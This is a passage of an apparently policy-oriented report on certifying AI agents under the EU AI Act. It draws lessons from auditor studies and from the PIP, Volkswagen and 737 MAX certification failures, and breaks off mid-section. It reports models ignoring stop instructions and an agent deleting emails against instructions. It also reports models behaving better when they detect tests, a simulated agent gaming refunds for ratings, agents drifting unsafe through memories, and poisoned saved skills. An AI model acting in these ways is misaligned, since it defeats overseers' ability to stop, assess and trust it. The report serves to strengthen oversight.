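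For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, they rely instead on the EU's code of practice. The code covers loss of control, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Act's duties on these developers already apply, unlike its duties on high-risk systems.

### Stopping an agent

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that human oversight cannot depend on a file the agent can edit. The same reasoning applies to the stop function in Article 14. Ordinary engineering tests can check an external switch that ends the agent's process or cancels its passwords and access keys.

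An assessor can start the agent on a long job, use the switch and time how long the agent keeps acting. The assessor can then try the cancelled keys and check the state of the half-finished work. The test must cover everything the agent has started or scheduled. Some of the agent programs that Bisconti and colleagues compared can delegate work to other agents, and one, Hermes, can schedule jobs for later, so ending the main process may leave others running. The agent's account should also have no permission to restart the process or issue new keys. These checks have clear results, and the provider can repeat them after every update.

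A provider could instead rely on the model to obey an instruction to stop, but some models have not done so in tests. An assessor should therefore not accept a typed instruction as the stop function, even if the model obeyed every one during the assessment. Instructions to wait can also fail. Bisconti and colleagues cite a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent began deleting the researcher's emails despite instructions to wait for approval.

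Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better during an assessment than in use, just as some cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test. Good behaviour before release is then weaker evidence of compliance than the number of trials suggests, though bad behaviour is still full evidence against it. This problem largely does not affect an external switch, because the switch does not rely on the model. For duties that depend on the model's own behaviour, a certificate based only on tests before release needs support from monitoring in use.

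### Judging the documentation

An assessor who can't rely entirely on tests will rely more on the provider's file, but readers may disagree about whether a file shows compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement. Providers publish hardly any technical documentation, so the researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt addressed one of five articles, on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness. The researchers asked the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include a violation in the rest.

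Six people with legal training, some of them still students, rated how likely each system was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of them read each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from one strict reader and one lenient reader, and leaving them out would have raised the figure to 0.786. A provider's result may therefore depend on who reads its file. In the most extreme case, three readers rated the risk management of the same credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. On average, the readers disagreed most about the articles on data and on accuracy and robustness, whose wording leaves much to judgment.

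Ten language models then did the same task, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an agreement of 0.863, and came within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. This does not make it a better assessor than the lawyers, because their agreement was calculated with a different formula, and a median is easier to match than one person's ratings because it smooths out individual differences. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7% below it. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other measures.

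Language models may already be useful for a first reading, since an assessment costs 7,500 euros per system by one estimate. But a provider that assesses itself could pick a lenient model, just as others might shop around for a lenient notified body. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a good verdict from a model.

A more basic limit is that the experiment could not test whether a reader notices that a file is false, because the systems did not exist. Real assessors can also read source code, interview staff and ask follow-up questions.

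### Checking that the model on sale is the one that passed

Even an accurate file covers only the model version it describes. Customers often use a model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, and they cannot see which model produced the text. The company running the service could replace the assessed model with a cheaper or newer one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether an API serves the same model as a reference copy. They sent the same prompts to both and checked whether answers from different sources differed more than answers from the same source. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model or watermarking its output, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. Its false-alarm rate was 5%.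 In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, where false alarms alone would have produced one or two. Each test cost less than a dollar. The differences don't prove fraud, since a company may compress a model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on unofficial resellers of commercial models and again found mismatches, including in what one reseller sold as GPT-5. The paper cautions that a pass does not certify a service, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

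A dishonest provider can also replace the model for only a fraction of requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, included this tactic in a comparison of detection methods. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test for this tactic. The test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot pick them out and answer them with the right model.

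Detection is also harder because honest providers use different settings for randomness and repetition, which change the text too. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that, after allowing for these differences, adapted versions of the 2024 test and the rank-based test had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 short answers. The paper's own method calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, which honest providers' settings tend to cause, and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and each audit cost less than 16 US cents in charges. The researchers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, created the substitutions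 themselves by mixing answers from different models.

In one of the three weaker results, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The method detected it at most 7% of the time in long answers, even when the substitute handled a quarter of all requests. This result is especially relevant to conformity assessment because a provider trying to avoid a new assessment would probably replace one release with the next. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which an assessor of a closed model will rarely have.

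An assessor without access to a model's weights could record how the model responds during the assessment and check for changes later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and can detect a single step of further training. Most services do not disclose those probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's text output. It finds prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, so that a small change in the model noticeably changes how often each one appears. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

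An authority could afford to run such a test continuously, but harmless maintenance would also set off alarms. An alarm would give the authority a reason to ask the provider about a change, but it would not show whether the change affected compliance.

Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to get firmer proof, which would require the provider's cooperation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a secure enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of a computer that even the operator cannot look into. The provider loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later receive answers with a signature showing that the audited model produced them.

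The audit does not require the provider to reveal the model or the auditor to reveal the questions. That would suit notified bodies, which may demand access to a model only as a last resort.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Each token cost about 48 times as much. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, so an audit of one is imperfect evidence about the other. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

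Everyone involved must also trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. A poor test is still uninformative if its record is signed. The main difficulty for agents is that the enclave starts every session with an empty memory to prevent leaks. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next would need a different design.

### Agents that learn from their work

An agent may become less safe after passing an assessment, even if its model stays the same, because its notes, tools and procedures have changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after such changes. In one experiment, an agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and then received requests for harmful code. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, on websites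 or in a simulated household. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three safety tests.

| Study | Agent and what changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Coding agent (Qwen3-Coder-480B), lessons from programming tasks | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Coding agent (Qwen2.5-72B), workflow automatically optimised for performance | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
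| Zhao and colleagues | Web agent (Claude 4.5 Sonnet), memories of harmless web tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Web agent (Qwen3-32B), memories of harmless web tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 62% | 76% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Household agent (GPT-4o), memories of harmless chores | Harmful requests carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |

The longer prompts alone might have caused the decline, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rate of harmful behaviour then stayed within 3.3 percentage points of its original level. The content of the memories therefore explains the larger increases, though some of the smallest increases, of about two points, could be noise.

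The memories mostly described how to get things done, and the agents became more likely to act when they should have refused. In a minority of cases, the memory had only fixed a formatting error that had kept the agent from finishing the harmful task. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but the agents then refused more harmless ones.

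A decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety dropped sharply. This was one simulation with few questions, but a provider that checked its agent once a year could easily miss such a change for months.

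Tools that agents write for themselves carry similar risks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. In the second, using that tool carelessly could do damage, for instance because the archive contained a malicious file path. The agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average.

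Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, isolated the effect of saved skills, which are written procedures that an agent reuses, by erasing everything else after each task. In each of 25 sequences, an agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a fresh session. In a malicious task, a user might ask for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and tell the agent to save it as the standard set-up. If someone later asks for the standard set-up, the agent installs that script again.

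All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the fresh session. Every agent ran on the same underlying model, and most employers would probably expose an agent to fewer malicious requests than this test did. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) went further in *MemEvoBench* and planted most of the misleading memories themselves, so their high failure rates measure how well agents resist contaminated memories, not how quickly they drift in ordinary work.

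Providers can reduce these effects, but no remedy has removed them. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Mao and colleagues got better results by checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when it retrieved it. On one agent, this cut the rate of harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%, though the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks there. A second version that protected useful steps reduced harm by 16 points and usefulness by only 1.3 points.

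An assessor could use the same experimental design before release. The assessor would run the safety tests, give the agent a fixed set of ordinary tasks to learn from, and run the tests again. If the results changed by more than the provider's plan for predetermined changes allowed, the agent would fail. A pass would apply only to agents that learn from similar tasks, so the provider would also have to repeat the tests on copies in use.

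## Studies of paid inspectors and approval regimes

An assessor with a good test for an agent may still have reasons not to report what it finds, especially if an honest verdict could lose it a valuable client. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the best evidence on how paid assessors behave comes from inspectors of factories, cars and medical devices.

### A trial with polluting factories in Gujarat

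Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files a false report can lose its licence.

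Plants and auditors said a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

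1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

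Late in the second year, the engineers also checked some plants that had kept the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

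Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, whereas the engineers found only 14% in that range. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants with the new arrangement were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

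The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Honest reports probably gave these plants the most reason to clean up, because the regulator was much more likely to punish large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time for small violations.

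The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped just when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that it had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still not take measurements if nobody checks. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit. This reasoning is plausible, and a regulator that adopted only one of the changes could not expect the same results. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with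 the auditors.

### Competition, familiarity and who pays

The Gujarat trial changed the rules for auditors but did not vary how much they competed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied competition among the private garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't offer discounts, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

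The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis allowed for. Since only 7% of cars failed, even the lowest estimate means that one more competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

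This was an observational study, so garages with many competitors might have tested cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. The 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and have no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Competition had its largest effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. Cleaner cars would not easily explain all of these patterns, so competition very likely made the garages more lenient.

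Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a different sign of manipulation. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The results also changed abruptly at the legal threshold, much as the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. An authority could look for the same pattern in AI test reports if many providers report scores on the same test against the same pass mark.

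*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. The auditors checked working conditions against the buyers' codes of conduct and reported 6.5 violations per audit on average. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before.

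Training had the opposite effect. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Repeat audits of the same factory found fewer and fewer violations, but conditions may have improved.

The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results. But nobody re-inspected the factories, and a factory that paid for its own audit may have prepared better for it, so the 8% difference may overstate the effect of who pays. Even so, it is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, where auditors also faced back-checks and plants could not dismiss them. The comparison is loose because the settings differ, but it suggests that changing only who pays would achieve part of what the Gujarat package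 did.

### Devices approved first in the EU or the United States

Medical devices allow a comparison of whole approval systems. In the EU, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device chooses and pays a notified body to assess it. In the United States, a public agency, the FDA, reviews the device. If paid assessors are more lenient, the devices they approve should have more safety problems after approval. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Hwang and colleagues compared safety alerts and recalls for devices approved first in the EU with those for devices approved first in the United States.

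The two groups could differ for several reasons besides who assessed them. Manufacturers choose where to apply first, and a firm with a novel device and little clinical evidence had good reason to start in Europe, where the law then required less evidence. Such a device might be riskier whoever assessed it. The legal standards also differ, so a strict and honest notified body could lawfully approve a device that the FDA would reject.

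A device that has been on the market longer has also had more time to reveal its faults, so comparisons between devices can be misleading unless researchers account for each device's years of use. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, studied ten heart and blood-vessel treatments and found that authorisation in Europe and in the United States came three to seven years apart. A manufacturer may also correct a fault in Europe before applying for authorisation in the United States.

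Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because somebody has to notice a fault and report it. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a review, describes Heneghan and colleagues' study of British data, in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010 while the national authority's alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times more dangerous in four years, so much of the increase probably reflects changes in reporting. Similarly, a country with many recalls may have worse devices or a more vigilant authority.

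Researchers could separate some of these causes if they could see the evidence behind each approval, but in Europe they usually cannot. Heneghan and colleagues asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data, and only four supplied them. More recently, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* still found very little evidence on EU approvals, because little of the data is public. It also found that even within the FDA, studies comparing recalls under the two main approval routes contradict one another.

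The device comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about paid assessors than the Gujarat trial. Under the AI Act, the provider's technical documentation generally remains confidential, so outside researchers won't be able to tell whether AI assessors are lenient unless authorities publish more than they do for medical devices.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of assessors

Partly because of a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU replaced its medical-device laws with a stricter regulation that began to apply in May 2021. It demanded more clinical evidence from manufacturers and more expertise from notified bodies, all of which had to qualify again. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' own association, reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 36 in 2022 and 52 in 2025.

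Manufacturers needed new certificates faster than these bodies could issue them. In November 2022, BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* reported that more than 17,000 certificates under the old laws would expire by the end of 2024. The EU then extended the old certificates, subject to conditions, in most cases until the end of 2027 or 2028.

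The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) is the latest survey for the European Commission and covers the period up to 28 February 2026. All 53 notified bodies for medical devices and laboratory diagnostics responded. The totals below are for medical devices only and count from the first designations of notified bodies.

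| Date | Applications received | Certificates issued | Applications per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 8.2 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4.1 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 2.9 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 2.3 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 1.8 |

Notified bodies have been catching up, but applications still outnumber certificates by almost 15,000. This difference is only a rough measure of the backlog. The application count includes refused and withdrawn applications and requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates, and a few bodies have changed how they count.

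Certification is also slow. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier survey released in August 2025, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months on average to assess a manufacturer's quality management system together with a product, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. The manufacturer was responsible for 58% of that time, so hiring more assessors would remove only some of the delay.

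The EU has also tried deadlines. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a consultancy's web page, lists new maximum times for each stage of a first certification, which add up to 260 days. A deadline protects manufacturers from slow assessors, but it may also lead an assessor to approve a doubtful file instead of asking another question.

By February 2026 notified bodies had refused only 989 of about 32,000 applications, or roughly 3%. In the 2025 survey, the most common reasons for refusal were that the application was incomplete (39%) or that the notified body had no authority to assess that kind of device (26%). Manufacturers can correct faults during the assessment or withdraw, so the low refusal rate does not prove leniency, and it is a poor measure of how many unsafe devices the assessors stop.

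Some products never reach an assessor. More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. It is unclear whether patients lost good devices or bad ones. The surveys measure how many certificates are issued and how many months they take, so they can't show whether the stricter rules have made devices safer.

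### What carries over to AI

For most high-risk AI systems, the provider does its own assessment, so there is no outside auditor to assign at random or pay from a central fund. The Gujarat auditors were separate firms that could lose their licences, and they still misreported when a client paid them. A provider that assesses its own agent has even more to gain from a favourable result, though it is also liable if the agent causes harm. Back-checks are the only part of the package that could work without an outside assessor. A market surveillance authority could repeat the provider's tests on a random sample of agents, without notice, and tell all providers in advance how likely a check is.

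Back-checks require something that two people can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, the legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineers used the same methods as the auditors. Back-checks would work equally well for a stop function, an agent's logs or its score on a fixed set of tasks, but badly for duties that depend on judgment, such as "appropriate" accuracy. If the agent has a memory, the provider would also need to keep a copy of the version it tested.

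Where a notified body is involved, the AI Act addresses some of the problems these studies found. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the national accreditation body also monitors the assessors it has accredited.

| Finding | Closest rule for notified bodies under the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who compete for clients are more lenient | Notified bodies tell each other about refusals, and the Commission assigns the assessor for systems under the AI Office | Other providers choose their own assessor |
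| Factory auditors report fewer violations when the factory pays | Duty of independence and impartiality | The provider pays, even when the Commission assigns the assessor |
| Back-checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat | Monitoring by the accreditation body or the state | Routine retesting of a random share of assessed systems |
| Better-trained auditors report more violations | Duty to have qualified staff | A separate test of competence with AI agents |
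| Auditors report fewer violations at factories they already know | None in the assessment procedure | A duty to rotate assessors |

Some of these gaps would be hard to close while few outsiders know how to test an agent. Random assignment needs a pool of competent assessors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Rotation brings a fresh perspective but loses what the previous team learned about a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client.

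A shortage of assessors has one advantage, which is that a notified body with a long waiting list loses little by refusing a client. The New York study also suggests that inspectors with fewer rivals are stricter. But a shortage causes delays, which are an argument for weakening or postponing the rules, as happened with medical devices.

From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will require the notified bodies that certify medical devices to check any high-risk AI in them as well. If certification still takes 13 to 18 months, a manufacturer that wants to launch a new device on that date will have to sign a contract with a notified body between February and July 2027. Biometric systems add to the demand for assessors, which would grow much more if the Commission extended third-party assessment to hiring or credit. The number of notified bodies for medical devices took five years to grow from 18 to 52,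 even though the industry already had experienced assessors.

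## Case reports of certified products that failed

Courts and official inquiries can trace a product from its certificate to the harm it caused, because they can demand documents and question witnesses. Studies of paid inspectors rarely do this, though they can estimate how many bad products pass inspection. Breast implants from the French company PIP, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX all had official approval. In each case the assessor missed the fault for a different reason.

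### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the implants' design, which it certified in March 2004. The design file listed one filling, a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV had to check PIP's procedures and paperwork, but the law did not require it to open an implant.

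TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never had an implant inspected, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. When employees heard an audit was coming, they hid the gel. They also deleted purchases for it from the company's computer records. But they didn't alter the records of the approved gel, which showed purchases falling sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. Estimates of the number of women affected range from about 300,000 (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*) to more than 400,000 (FDAnews,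 *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*).

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the country's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the Court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But it had to stay alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step needed to find out. The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages from them to national law.

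The French courts then had to decide whether TÜV had seen such evidence. TÜV argued that PIP made many products and held stocks of materials, so matching gel purchases to implants would have been complicated, and nobody had reason to attempt it. It added that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, which was average for the industry. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected TÜV's argument in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). It upheld the finding that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the suspicion.

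A duty to read the records is somewhat circular if it arises only from a warning sign in those records, because an auditor would have to read them to find the sign. The French court avoided this problem because the auditors had admitted checking PIP's purchasing department, so they had had access to the evidence. An auditor who had never asked for those records might have had a better defence.

In a second ruling on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation said the auditors had noted large and recurring departures from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints. They had then played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grown steadily closer to the company.

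Compensation has been slow. In 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional 3,000 euros, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. Reuters reported in *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) that thirteen women later won an average of 16,555 euros. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had breached its duties, but set aside the Aix court's order to compensate the victims. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon.

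TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. That is true, but a certifier can be both deceived and careless. Thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, the French courts had still not settled what TÜV owed. Liability that takes this long to settle gives auditors little reason to ask manufacturers difficult questions.

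Certification failed because the assessor lacked sufficient access to what it needed to see and sufficient incentive to report it. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation addresses both problems. A notified body must now make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the highest risk class, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

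An AI provider that secretly replaces the assessed model with a cheaper one commits the same kind of fraud. A version of the gel check would work if the provider buys its model from a supplier, because the supplier's invoices should match the amount of work the provider says the model has done. But the AI Act does not require notified bodies to carry out any unannounced audits.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

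Before a manufacturer can sell a car model, it needs official approval that the model meets pollution limits. When Volkswagen sought approval for its diesel cars, the emissions test was done in a laboratory, where a driver ran the car on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen's cars passed, and the authorities saw genuine measurements of actual cars.

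Volkswagen's software made its cars' pollution controls less effective on the road than in tests, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued on 18 September 2015. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested, and ran the controls fully only if it was. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

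The evidence of fraud came from a study intended to show that diesel cars in the United States were cleaner than those in Europe. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of the US cars with measuring equipment in the boot. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers at California's state laboratory. Neither the road nor the laboratory results would have proved much alone. Hills or hard driving could have caused the high road readings, but the BMW faced similar conditions and did much better.

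The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December for a software update, which California's regulator tested and found inadequate. After a year of questions had failed to get an admission, regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016. The threat to future sales led Volkswagen to admit the deception in September 2015, sixteen months after the results were published.

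About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and paid a penalty of 2.8 billion dollars, on top of much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners. In Germany it paid 1 billion euros in 2018, but only 5 million of that was a fine, the maximum the law allowed. The other 995 million was the company's financial gain, as calculated by prosecutors. If the law had not let them take back that gain, Volkswagen would have paid only 5 million euros, far too little to deter a company of its size.

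A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but that no national authority had searched for the banned software. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that software that lowers a car's emissions during approval tests in order to pass them is an unlawful defeat device.

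The legal limit was clear enough, and anyone with portable equipment could check whether a car met it. But the official procedure tested cars only in a laboratory, so the authorities could not observe whether they complied in normal use. The EU added a road test to the approval procedure in 2017, and *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) extended the checks to cars already sold.

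Under this regulation, which has applied since September 2020, each member state must test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered there, and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million new registrations must run 50 tests, at least ten of them on emissions. Approval authorities can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms. The Commission can run its own tests, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros for each non-compliant vehicle.

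Fifty tests are few for a market with hundreds of models, but Volkswagen had installed the same software in every car of a given type, so one well-chosen test could expose them all. The same is true of an AI agent whose copies are identical, though less so once each copy has its own memory.

AI models that recognise tests defeat an assessment in the same way as Volkswagen's software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn to behave this way in training without its provider intending it. An authority could apply the same remedy by comparing an agent's assessment results with a sample of its real work. A large gap would be a reason to investigate even if nobody could yet explain it. The AI Act sets no minimum number of such tests.

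### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a variant of a design first certified in 1967, so assessors concentrated on what had changed. One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the new, larger engines affected the aircraft's stability.

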